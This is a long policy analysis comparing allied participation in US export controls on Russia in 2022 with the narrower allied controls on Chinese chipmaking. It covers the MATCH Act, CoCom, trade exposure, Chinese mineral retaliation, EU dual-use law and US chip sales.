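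### How the bill differs from the 2022 exemption

Like the Russia rules of February 2022, the MATCH Act would exempt an ally from US jurisdiction if the ally controlled its own exports. In 2022, however, US officials negotiated with allies before publishing a rule that exempted the governments that had agreed to act. The MATCH Act would instead start with a deadline and leave officials to reach agreement by then.

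The standard would also be stricter. In 2022 BIS exempted South Korea based on a promise to impose controls, but under the bill, officials could certify an ally's controls only once they were in force. An ally that complied after the deadline would not be guaranteed relief, because under the House and Senate texts officials "may" lift the US controls but are not required to.

South Korea's reversal over Russia in March 2022 is the best evidence that such pressure can work. But South Korea had already decided to join the sanctions, and Washington was asking it to complete a policy its government supported in principle. The Dutch government accepts some controls on chipmaking tools for China but rejects the wider restrictions that Congress wants.

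A deadline in law would make the American threat more credible, since officials could not quietly let it pass. The Senate bill gives them slightly more discretion. They could extend US controls to an ally only after certifying that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially harm national security, and an administration that wanted to keep talking might decline to do so. Sponsors can argue that more than three years of talks without a deadline have left large gaps, though the Dutch can point out that they widened their controls in 2024 and 2025 without one.

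If the Netherlands still refused, the United States would have to enforce its rules on ASML with less Dutch help. It could cut off ASML's supply of American components, but chip plants in the United States need ASML's machines.

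## First explanation: the threat allies saw and the cost of joining

People most often give two reasons why so many allies followed the United States on Russia and so few on China. Russia had invaded a European country, while the military use of Chinese chips was a future danger. China was also a much larger customer than Russia and could do more damage to a government that offended it. Both explanations are partly right, but they don't fit every case. New Zealand joined against Russia without fearing a Russian attack, Taiwan did little about chip exports to China despite the threat of a Chinese invasion, and Japan and the Netherlands restricted their toolmakers even though those companies sold a great deal to Chinese customers.

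### An attack and a forecast

Allies imposed the controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and governments could identify the aggressor and the victim that same day. The October 2022 controls on China were based on a forecast that China would use advanced chips to build better weapons and might one day use them against the United States or its allies. A government could accept everything BIS wrote about Chinese supercomputers and still consider a war unlikely.

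Two months before the October rule, Weinstein (2022) said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that allies were unlikely to treat China as they had treated Russia in any scenario "short of an invasion of Taiwan". She also recalled that when members of Congress wished the United States had imposed its controls on Russia earlier, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, told them he did not think allies would have responded the same way before Russia invaded Ukraine.

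Estevez's view can be reconciled with the evidence that allies had agreed to the controls before 24 February if that agreement was conditional. Allies promised to act if Russia attacked, and no company had to stop a shipment until it did. On chips, the United States asked allies for immediate restrictions against a danger that might never materialise.

Weinstein's prediction has held up fairly well. No group the size of the Russia coalition has formed against China in the four years since. But allies will evidently accept narrow controls in peacetime. Japan and the Netherlands adopted them, and by December 2024 BIS recognised 14 governments as having equivalent controls on at least some quantum and chip technology.

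### Which allies felt threatened

Fear of attack poorly explains who joined against Russia. Australia, New Zealand and Singapore all acted early, though none had reason to expect a Russian invasion. Singapore adopted export controls because it objected to the violation of another state's sovereignty, while Poland did so because it feared Russia. By October 2022, China had done nothing comparable that would make distant governments feel a rule like sovereignty was under threat.

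Fear of China does not predict the chip controls well. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, compares how the main suppliers of chip technology see China. The United States sees China as its chief rival. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and a long history of conflict, and has moved closer to Washington. South Korea and Taiwan worry about antagonising Beijing, being drawn into a war between China and the United States, and economic retaliation. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat, and NATO's growing concern about China comes largely from China's support for Russia.

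Japan's controls match its view of the threat from China. The Netherlands restricted the most important machines even though it has much less to fear. Taiwan has more to fear from China than any other supplier but has left most control of its chip sales to the United States. Being close to China can make a government more cautious about imposing controls, because China, which might attack it, could also be the first to retaliate.

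An invasion does not always produce a coalition. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 also had a clear date and victim, but South Korea imposed no sanctions. The 2022 attack was far larger and aimed at Kyiv. If allies respond to the scale of an attack, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan or seizure of a small outlying island might bring a much weaker response than a full invasion of Taiwan.

### What a war over Taiwan would change

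The United States wants chip controls to keep China from building better weapons before any war. If allies join only after an invasion, their controls would come too late for that, though they could still make it harder for China to replace the weapons it uses up.

Weinstein also warned against expecting controls on China to have the same results as those on Russia. China was already much more self-sufficient than Russia, she said, and could take some technologies from research to production without going abroad. The allies would also be imposing controls during a supply crisis. A war over Taiwan could stop its production of advanced chips regardless of export controls. An invasion would make allies more willing to act but also make acting more expensive, and it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

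She urged the United States to turn the Russia coalition into a permanent regime that included Taiwan, so that governments would have common rules and working contacts before a crisis. No such regime exists. Allies could still agree in advance on controls that would apply only if China attacked, much as they did over Russia in early 2022. But at that time they had intelligence that an invasion was imminent, and Russia bought comparatively little from them.

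### CoCom had easier conditions

*Hard Then, Harder Now* draws its main comparison with CoCom, the Cold War committee on exports to the Soviet bloc. In one respect little has changed, because the United States and its closest allies again hold most of the advanced technology. In three others, the article argues, CoCom had it easier:

- **Threat.** Its members belonged to military alliances formed against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba kept reminding them of the danger of war.
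- **Trade.** The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 percent of their trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
- **Organisation.** CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once. US officials now negotiate with one government at a time, which gives Chinese firms time to stockpile.

On the first two points, Russia in 2022 was much more like the Soviet bloc than like China. The third point cannot explain why the two recent cases turned out differently, since the Russia coalition also formed without a body like CoCom.

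*From CoCom to Collapse*, an article in the student publication SAIS Observer, attributes CoCom's success partly to American economic weight. The United States produced nearly 40 percent of world output in 1960 and now produces less than 26 percent. That decline may explain why coalitions are harder to build than in 1950, but it doesn't explain why allies responded differently to the two sets of controls, because the American share hardly changed between the Russia controls of February 2022 and the China chip controls of October 2022.

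CoCom's record better supports the threat explanation, because the committee stayed in place while its members' fear of the Soviet Union rose and fell. During the détente of the 1970s, members requested thousands of exceptions a year. French companies sold the Soviet Union milling machines that exceeded CoCom's limits, and the French government later defended the sales by saying that détente had been "in vogue" at the time. Toshiba Machine of Japan turned down similar Soviet requests until it learned of the French sales. It then joined the Norwegian company Kongsberg in supplying machines that the Soviet Union used to make much quieter submarine propellers.

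The Toshiba case also shows that a shared threat did not ensure compliance. Japan and Norway both had Soviet forces nearby, but companies in both countries broke the rules. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 did not unite CoCom's members either. Washington pressed for tighter restrictions on personal computers, while its partners objected to using CoCom as "a political instrument" in response to Soviet behaviour.

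### What allies sold to Russia and China

Official trade statistics for 2021, the last full year before either set of controls, show how much more the allies sold to China than to Russia. The figures are rounded, and the EU's shares exclude trade between its members.

| Exporter | To Russia | Share of exports | To China | Share of exports | China compared with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €89 billion | 4% | €223 billion | 10% | 2.5 times |
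| Japan | ¥0.9 trillion | 1% | ¥18 trillion | 22% | About 20 times |
| South Korea | $10 billion | 1.5% | $163 billion | 25% | About 16 times |

The gap is very large for Japan and South Korea but fairly modest for the EU. These totals are only a rough guide to what the controls would cost, because neither set of controls covered all trade. The controls on Russia covered ordinary aircraft parts and electronics, while those on China covered one industry.

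The direct costs to Europe look similar in the two cases. In the talks before the invasion, European governments expected their companies to lose several billion dollars a year in Russian revenue. ASML's sales to China came to about €3 billion in 2022 and roughly €9.8 billion in 2025, and the Dutch controls never covered all of them. Europe accepted a loss of this size over Russia within weeks, so the size of the loss alone cannot explain its reluctance over China.

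Losses from the Russia controls were spread over many companies in 27 countries, whereas a ban on selling chipmaking tools to China would fall mainly on ASML and its suppliers. The Dutch government would have to defend the ban at home, and China could respond by restricting the rest of its trade with Europe. SWP found in 2023 that many Europeans saw a coalition against Chinese interests as a direct provocation, and that EU policymakers regarded the Russia controls as an "exceptional" case.

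South Korea had much more to lose directly. Its chip sales to China were worth $66 billion in 2022, more than six times its total exports to Russia in 2021. Controls limited to advanced chips would have stopped only part of that trade, but Samsung and SK Hynix also had factories in China that they could not move. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the chairman of SK Hynix as saying "We won't be able to recover" about losing the Chinese market.

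### Europe's dependence on Russian gas

Germany and Italy joined the coalition even though Russia supplied about 45 percent of the EU's imported gas in 2021, so governments must weigh more than the cost of a quarrel when they decide whether to join.

European governments joined the technology controls partly because the controls did not cut off Russian gas. They adopted the measures they could afford and postponed restrictions on gas, which would have cost them too much. This suggests that cost affected what they agreed to restrict more than whether they took part.

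But Russia could still cut off the gas itself. During 2022 it stopped most of its pipeline deliveries to the EU, and energy prices soared. European governments may have underestimated this risk in February, but the EU kept its export controls after prices rose and went on to widen them. Even severe retaliation may not change a government's policy if it considers the matter serious enough.

The cost of the break with Russia probably made Europe less willing to risk further losses in China. SWP reported that European companies' returns had shrunk since the start of the war, because of lost business in Russia and higher energy costs, and that companies were pressing governments not to endanger trade with China as well. European governments might have been more receptive to a request to restrict sales to China a year earlier.

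### The toolmakers' sales to China

According to the accounts of the main chipmaking tool companies, ASML made about 14 percent of its sales in China in 2022, and Tokyo Electron about a quarter in the year to March 2023. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research each made around 30 percent there in their 2022 financial years. The United States acted first although its companies depended most on China, and the Netherlands, whose company depended on it least, followed 329 days later. Washington's stronger sense of danger explains this timing better than the sales figures do.

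Japan and the Netherlands, the usual counterexamples to the cost explanation, both restricted a valuable trade, but their toolmakers' later sales to China make them less convincing. China's share of ASML's sales rose to about 36 percent in 2024, and its share of Tokyo Electron's was above 40 percent in the year to March 2025. Chinese chipmakers were buying the many tools that the new controls did not cover, and stocking up in case the controls were extended to them. China's share of sales at Applied Materials and Lam was also higher in 2024 than in 2022, then fell to around 30 percent or slightly more in 2025.

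The two allies thus joined at little immediate cost. They declined or delayed measures that would have cost more, such as a ban on servicing or on sales to named Chinese chipmakers. The Chinese shares of 2024 were high partly because the controls were so narrow, so they cannot explain why the governments hesitated in 2022.

The Dutch government's decision in September 2024 to extend its controls to older immersion machines counts against the cost explanation, because ASML was then more dependent on China than it had been before the controls. Chinese chipmakers had already bought many of these machines, which lessened the impact. China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen, to about 30 percent in 2025 and, according to IO+, about a fifth by December 2026. That makes further restrictions somewhat easier for the Dutch government to accept, though it still opposes those in the MATCH Act.

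### China's mineral controls

Besides losing sales, allies that joined the controls could face Chinese retaliation. In early 2023 SWP noted that China had not yet substantially retaliated against the US controls. It expected that China might instead target smaller countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted matching controls. China had earlier retaliated against Canada, arresting two Canadians after Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at American request.

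China's main economic weapon since then has been its hold on minerals. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its order on chipmaking tools, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. The timing suggested a warning to the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States, but the rule applied to every country. The main measures since then, with their status in early December 2026, are:

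| Start | Measure | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | All countries | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to military users | United States | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | All countries | In force |
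| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, related technology and some battery materials | All countries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets used in cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to the Global Rift newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China's October 2025 rules also covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, an approach it borrowed from the American foreign direct product rule.

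China suspended the October measures after a deal with President Trump, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension now expires on the same day as the BIS suspension of its rule on companies owned by Entity List members. China separately extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium and related materials to American buyers, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

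Such pressure appears to have changed American policy too. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that in 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports to China of chip design software and the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US rules. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly in return for looser mineral controls. Allies with smaller economies and less leverage have good reason to expect that such pressure would be harder for them to resist.

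Most Chinese retaliation over the chip controls came after the allied decisions it might explain. When the United States asked for help in October 2022, China had not yet used minerals against the controls, so allies had to judge the risk from earlier disputes. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, for example, China curbed group tourism to the country and closed many of the retailer Lotte's Chinese stores. More recently, China has told South Korean companies that they will lose access to Chinese rare earths if they send American military contractors equipment containing them.

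### Pressure on Japan since late 2025

Japan has faced the heaviest pressure from China of any ally, but not because of chips. In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan might intervene militarily if China attacked Taiwan. China began holding back mineral shipments soon afterwards. Chavez (2026) reported in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* that China did not specify which items its new January restrictions covered, though experts thought they could include rare earths.

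On 24 February 2026 China's commerce ministry announced measures against 40 Japanese companies. On 29 June it prohibited dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). By then a slowdown in Chinese mineral exports, including tungsten and rare earths for magnets, was hurting Japanese manufacturers, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* found in Chinese trade data that the affected items mainly had defence uses.

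In October, after the Financial Times reported that Tokyo had sought American help to get China's export controls on Japan eased, China's foreign ministry defended them as a way to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" (Global Times, *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*, 2026). The controls were still in place in early December. On 2 December the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, citing Japan's Nikkei, reported that 12 experts, including former senior security and finance officials, had warned that Japan might have to ration rare earths among companies and industries if the controls continued.

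This episode is strong evidence that China can hurt an ally, but weak evidence that it punishes allies for chip controls, because Japan restricted chipmaking tools in 2023 and widened the list in 2025 without provoking retaliation on this scale. It is more relevant to Weinstein's scenario. China punished Japan for a statement about what Japan might do in a war over Taiwan, so governments that prepared joint controls for such a war could expect similar treatment if their plans became public.

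The response from Japan's partners may have further discouraged others. The SAIS Observer points out that leaders of the G7 and the Quad (the United States, Japan, Australia and India) answered the February measures with statements of concern but no countermeasures. Russia's retaliation in 2022 hit many members of a large coalition together, whereas an ally that offends China may have to absorb the damage largely alone.

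### The Nexperia dispute

The Netherlands had its own confrontation over Nexperia, a Dutch manufacturer owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes some of the simplest chips, which carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block decisions at the company, citing serious management failures. A day earlier, BIS had extended its restrictions on Entity List companies to firms they owned, which covered Nexperia because Wingtech was on the list.

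China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, where the company finished most of its products. Carmakers in Europe and elsewhere warned they might have to stop production. China then began allowing civilian shipments, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

The dispute has since moved to the courts, and neither side has won. On 1 September 2026 Wingtech disclosed that a Chinese court had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech for damages it estimated at $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

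On 11 November an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the order had no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). Court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might take a stake in Nexperia. Wingtech says they have also proposed separating Nexperia's Chinese operations from the rest of the company (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

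The quarrel was over control of a company, not an export licence, so it does not show how China would respond to a wider Dutch ban on ASML's machines. Although the most advanced machines give the Netherlands leverage over China, the quarrel showed Dutch officials how quickly a technology dispute with China could threaten factories in other European countries, even when the chips involved cost only a few cents.

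### The April 2026 regulation

China has also made it riskier for companies to obey foreign rules. It passed a law against foreign sanctions in 2021, and on 13 April 2026 it published Decree 835, a regulation that took effect at once. According to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), the decree bars anyone from carrying out, or helping to carry out, a foreign measure that China considers unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction. It also lets the government put foreign companies and individuals that promote such measures on a "malicious entity list", and lets Chinese companies harmed by the measures sue.

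The law firm Debevoise (2026) explained that this adds to China's existing powers to retaliate against foreign companies that implement foreign sanctions. A companion regulation, Decree 834, protects China's supply chains. US officials have warned that China could use it to punish companies for auditing Chinese suppliers or moving orders elsewhere.

If ASML refused a Chinese order because the US foreign direct product rule required an American licence, China could treat the refusal as assisting an unlawful foreign measure, and the customer could sue ASML in China. If the Dutch minister refused a licence instead, China would find it harder to call the refusal extraterritorial, because the machine would be leaving Dutch territory. The regulation therefore adds to the risks for foreign companies if Washington extends its own law to them, as the MATCH Act would require. It may give those companies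 a reason to prefer a control by their own government, although Beijing could still retaliate against that government in other ways.

The Chinese justice ministry had used Decree 835 twice by the end of November 2026, both times against the European Union. On 15 May it ruled against an EU subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. On 19 August it ruled against an investigation connected with the retailer JD.com's planned takeover of the German company Ceconomy (Xinhua, *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs*, 2026).

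On 30 November three US government departments warned American companies about six new Chinese decrees, including Decree 835, all of them in force. Stan (2026) reported in *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* that one of them lets the Chinese state, in a national emergency, license a protected foreign chip design without the owner's consent. China's commerce ministry rejected the warning as a smear the next day, according to *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes US business advisory on China* (2026).

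The regulation came too late to influence the allied decisions of 2022 to 2025, but the Dutch and Japanese governments must now take it into account. Neither of the two rulings concerned an export control, so toolmakers do not yet know how the ministry would treat a refused order for a machine.

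## Second explanation: legal powers, number of suppliers and US conduct

Some analysts attribute part of the weaker response on chips to allied law, because a government that fears China and is willing to offend it can still lack the legal power to stop a shipment. Others argue that the United States needed dozens of partners against Russia but only a few for chipmaking tools, or that it treated its allies better over Russia than over chips.

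### Sanctions law and export control law

Most allies built their export control laws around the lists of the four multilateral regimes. Kevin Wolf, the former head of US export administration, told the British Parliament in evidence published by CSET that allied agencies could, with rare exceptions, control only items on those lists and goods meant for weapons of mass destruction. One exception is New Zealand, whose customs law allows any control that is "necessary" and "in the public interest", according to Casey.

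The invasion of Ukraine did not change these laws, so governments used sanctions law instead. Wolf, in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, says the European and most other allies had to "shoehorn" their new controls into it. The EU amended its 2014 sanctions regulation on Russia on 25 February 2022, one day after the invasion began. The amendment, *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328*, took its definition of dual-use goods from the EU's ordinary control list. Sanctions law also let the EU ban goods not on that list and name particular buyers. Britain used its 2018 sanctions act in much the same way.

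Japan relied on its foreign exchange and trade law, which allows controls mainly to maintain international peace and security or to carry out international agreements. Casey explains that Japan could join the measures against Russia because other governments had coordinated them. The size of the coalition therefore made joining easier for Japan both legally and politically.

Sanctions are powerful but hard for the EU to adopt and keep. All 27 member governments must agree to them, and the trade restrictions on Russia lapse unless the governments renew them every six months. Ordinary export controls have no such expiry date.

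### What EU members can do about China

The EU's dual-use regulation gives member states more power than accounts of allied law usually suggest. Under Article 9 (European Union, 2021), a member state can ban or require a licence for exports of a dual-use item that is not on the EU's control list, for reasons of public security or human rights. It must explain its reasons to the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission publishes the state's own list of controlled items.

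Article 10 lets other members use that list without adopting it. If a Belgian company made a tool that was on the Dutch list but not on the EU's, Belgian officials could require a Belgian licence by telling the company that the tool might be meant for a use that threatened public security. But the officials would have to learn of the sale first, which makes Article 10 better suited to stopping individual suspicious shipments than to controlling a whole trade.

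| Legal basis | What it can restrict | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU sanctions | Goods, services and named buyers in one country | All 27 governments |
| EU control list | Listed items | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| National list, Article 9 | Further items, to all or certain destinations | One government |
| Another member's list, Article 10 | A particular export of an item on that list | The exporter's own authorities |

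Spain and the Netherlands were the first to have lists published under Article 9, in October 2023, according to the European Studies Unit's *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items*. Spain's list had taken effect on 7 June, 12 weeks before the Dutch one. It covered quantum computers, dry-etching tools, scanning electron microscopes and technology for gate-all-around transistors, much the same items that BIS put under worldwide control in September 2024.

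Casey writes that the Netherlands could restrict chipmaking tools partly because it tied them to human rights. Public security alone would probably have been sufficient grounds, since the Dutch order also cited the use of chips in advanced weapons. The Dutch did not have to wait for a new law, because the EU regulation that applied before 2021 had a similar provision.

The EU regulation allows controls on exports to "all or certain destinations". German officials have said that Germany can single out one country only through sanctions, but the regulation does not seem to require that. The Dutch order does not single out a country, which looks like a political choice as well as a legal habit.

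Some EU members have extended their controls beyond chipmaking tools. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Finland's national list covered high-performance chips, such as the graphics processors used for AI. National lists apply to all destinations outside the EU unless they specify otherwise, so Finland now controls exports of these chips to China. The control costs Finland little because few such chips are made there, but it shows that EU law permits members to adopt such controls.

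According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, the Commission's 2025 update of the common list got around Russia's veto and was the first to include items that the regimes had not agreed on. The update took effect on 15 November 2025, 68 days after the Commission adopted it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) justifies adding such items without a decision by the whole regime on the grounds that EU members had committed, as members of Wassenaar, to control them uniformly.

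### Where the law still limits allies

EU members have less power over buyers and services. They can require a licence for an unlisted product meant for military use only if the destination is under an arms embargo. The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal decision of the Council, the UN Security Council or the Organisation for Security and Cooperation in Europe. The EU's embargo on China dates from a declaration by European leaders in 1989, so it may not count. Britain removed that doubt from its own law in May 2022 by adding China to the countries covered by its military end-use control.

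The rules on technical assistance, which includes repair and training, are also tied to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. They exempt the minimum work needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a product that already has an export licence. Licensing a lithography machine for export therefore makes it harder to restrict its later servicing under these rules.

Germany faces a further difficulty in controlling the optics that Zeiss makes for ASML. A member state can sometimes require a licence for a transfer to another EU country if it knows that the goods will then leave the EU. It cannot do so if a company in the second country will process the goods first, as ASML does when it builds the optics into its machines.

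Such limits help explain why the allied controls on China leave out named chipmakers and most servicing, but not why allies took so long to control the items they could. The Dutch government already had the power in October 2022 that it used the following year. South Korea gained wider powers in August 2024 but had not used them for chips seven months later.

The EU's treatment of Chinese companies that supply Russia is stronger evidence against the legal explanation. Since February 2024 the EU has listed companies in mainland China under its Russia sanctions and restricted exports of dual-use goods to them. It could also use sanctions law against SMIC if all its members agreed, but they do not agree that building an advanced chip industry justifies the kind of restrictions they imposed for helping Russia's war.

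A lack of legal power can also be convenient for an allied government. Casey notes that the US foreign direct product rule may protect an ally from retaliation and domestic criticism, because its government can deny any part in the restriction. He quotes Wolf as saying that some allies privately welcome the rule because it does what they lack the authority or the will to do. Such a government has little reason to ask its parliament for stronger powers.

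### The proposal for a permanent regime

Wolf and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at CSET, proposed a more lasting remedy in May 2022. They wanted a fifth regime alongside the existing four, limited at first to a core group of democracies with advanced technology. It would adopt controls that Russia was blocking elsewhere and deal with problems outside the old regimes' mandates, such as China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies and the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights.

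They suggested that the governments first write down what they had already agreed to do about Russia. The governments would then adopt a charter and quickly agree on a first new control, most likely on goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes. Each member would have to give its export control agency the power to restrict unlisted goods and to name countries and buyers. In return, members would ease controls on trade with one another, and most US extraterritorial rules would not apply to their exports. The proposal extended the bargain behind the Russia exemption to other countries and technologies.

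Wolf and Weinstein thought the allies' cooperation on Russia would not last. Wolf again warned in his 2023 testimony that the "spirit, effectiveness, and urgency" of the work on Russia could fade unless allies made it part of their laws, policies and routines. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, also said in February 2023 that he believed a fifth mechanism was needed.

Most of the other replies Wolf received were polite explanations of why the idea would not work. Export control staff were already overstretched. Governments did not want to name particular countries as targets, and those with more trade at stake feared Chinese retaliation. Some foreign commentators saw no reason for their countries to join, since their companies could gain business if the United States restricted only its own. Wolf accepted that the concerns were valid but thought they could be overcome.

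A week after the October 2022 rule, two graduate students made a broader objection in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* (Vaughan and Feng, 2022). They argued that a new regime would probably have narrower support and looser restrictions than CoCom, given allies' trade with China and their weaker sense of threat. They also pointed out that chip companies use revenue from China to pay for research, so a wide ban could weaken the firms it was meant to keep ahead. Other sceptics, cited by Casey, thought small agreements on technologies with few suppliers could achieve most of what a new institution would.

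No fifth regime exists, but small agreements, including the January 2023 deal on chipmaking tools and the licence exception of September 2024, have served some of the same purposes. The licence exception rewarded governments for adopting matching controls, much as Wolf and Weinstein had suggested, but without a charter or a common policy on China.

The prediction that cooperation would fade has partly come true. The 38 governments remain on the Russia Exclusions List, and the EU was still widening its controls in 2026. But the US and the EU no longer tighten controls together, and the Trade and Technology Council held no ministerial meeting in 2025. A permanent body might have kept officials meeting and lists up to date, but it could not have made a new US administration want stricter controls, so the lack of one is probably not the main reason cooperation has weakened.

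### Many suppliers or few

The United States could do little on its own to restrict Russia's imports. It supplied about 5 percent of them, Kendler said in March 2022, while the coalition supplied roughly 50 percent. US exports of the newly controlled goods had already fallen by 99 percent from a year earlier, but Russia still had nearly all its other suppliers. Foreign direct product rules could reach some of those suppliers, but not the ones that used no American technology.

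Advanced chipmaking tools come from far fewer countries. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands make much of the world's supply, according to Casey. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon sell immersion machines. The Dutch and Japanese governments could therefore close most of the gap left by US law. Adding Portugal or New Zealand to the group would have stopped few additional sales.

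Comparing 37 or 38 partners with two therefore exaggerates the difference in allied support. A fairer measure is how many of the governments that mattered most joined the United States. In lithography, both of those governments joined, although late and only partly.

But Washington wanted more than two partners, as it also sought to restrict German components and South Korean tools and memory. The makers of parts and simpler tools are spread over more countries than the makers of lithography machines. The chip coalition is small partly because it needed fewer members than the Russia coalition, and partly because governments declined to act. That smaller need also cannot explain why the two governments that did join took most of a year, or why they did not adopt the US licensing policy.

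Each member of the smaller group has more power to refuse. In March 2022 the coalition's 33 partners together supplied about 45 percent of Russia's imports, an average of less than 1.5 percent each. If one small partner had stayed out, Russia would have gained little. But if the Netherlands refuses to restrict immersion machines, China keeps access to its main supplier, and other countries' restrictions on them achieve much less. The country that refuses may also win the orders that the others turn down. The Netherlands and Japan each had a reason to wait for the other because ASML and Nikon compete.

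A government whose decision matters this much also cannot claim that its controls would make no difference, and it is an obvious target for pressure. The Dutch response to the MATCH Act reflects both this influence and this exposure to pressure. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, rejected outside dictation but also sought help from other EU governments, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. President Emmanuel Macron said in Paris on 2 December that Europe "must show solidarity" when a member faces economic pressure, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

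Governments and companies that can refuse to join export controls do not always refuse. The EU supplied a large part of the coalition's exports to Russia, and any one of its 27 members could have blocked the sanctions, but none did. Taiwan's TSMC, which Russia could not easily replace, stopped supplying the Elbrus processors, though its business in Russia was small and US rules also covered many of its chips. By contrast, the Dutch government can refuse to join the chip controls on China, and a Dutch company has a great deal to lose from them.

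### What allies knew before October 2022

The usual view that the United States consulted its allies over Russia but presented them with a finished decision over China is mostly right, although allies had some warning about chips. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said publicly that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. American officials had also been pressing the Netherlands for months to stop sales of immersion machines, according to press reports that summer.

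Allies therefore knew broadly what Washington wanted, but they had not agreed on which tools to restrict, when to start or how to treat existing factories. BIS published its decisions on these points without waiting for theirs. In the Russian case, European officials had helped settle such questions before the US published its first rule, and governments that promised to match it were exempt from the start.

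US officials negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands for months before issuing the December 2024 export rule on China, and they exempted both countries. Both announced wider controls of their own in January 2025. In 2022 and 2023, without an agreement in advance, the two governments had taken about five months to announce their first controls. Consultation may have helped, but by 2024 both governments also had existing rules to amend, and neither agreed to restrict sales to named Chinese chipmakers.

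In August 2022 President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which reserved tax credits for electric cars assembled in North America. By that autumn the EU, Japan and South Korea had all objected. By contrast, the United States had suspended its disputes with the EU over aircraft subsidies and steel in 2021, a few months before it asked for help against Russia. The car dispute probably made the US request for chip controls on China less welcome, but Japan had the same complaint as South Korea and still restricted exports by its chip toolmakers.

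### Tariffs on allies

Trade relations became much worse in 2025. President Trump put tariffs on steel and aluminium from almost every country in March and on most other imports in April. By the end of July the EU, Japan and South Korea had accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of their goods. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries, including the Netherlands, with further tariffs over his attempt to acquire Greenland, but withdrew the threat within days.

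A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales for a partner that taxes Dutch exports. An ally may also doubt that a concession on chips would earn lasting goodwill, since the threat over Greenland came less than six months after the EU had accepted the new tariffs. But the tariffs cannot explain the slow response of 2022 and 2023, and allies kept adopting controls after the tariffs began. Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, and the EU expanded its control list that September.

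Tariffs can also put pressure on governments to join. Taiwan accepted detailed commitments on export controls in the same agreement that promised it a lower tariff rate. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones. Both cases suggest that tariffs can win at least written commitments. But the method is fragile, as the US Supreme Court soon overturned the tariffs on which Taiwan's agreement was based.

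### American AI chips for China

Approvals of American chip sales raise a more direct problem, because they concern the technology that allies are asked to withhold. President Trump blocked and then allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in 2025. On 8 December that year, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by BIS's measure of processing performance, and the October 2022 rule would have kept it out of China.

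In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. Applicants had to show that their sales would not cause shortages for American customers and that the buyer had adequate safeguards. BIS also required independent testing in the United States and limited shipments to China in proportion to US sales.

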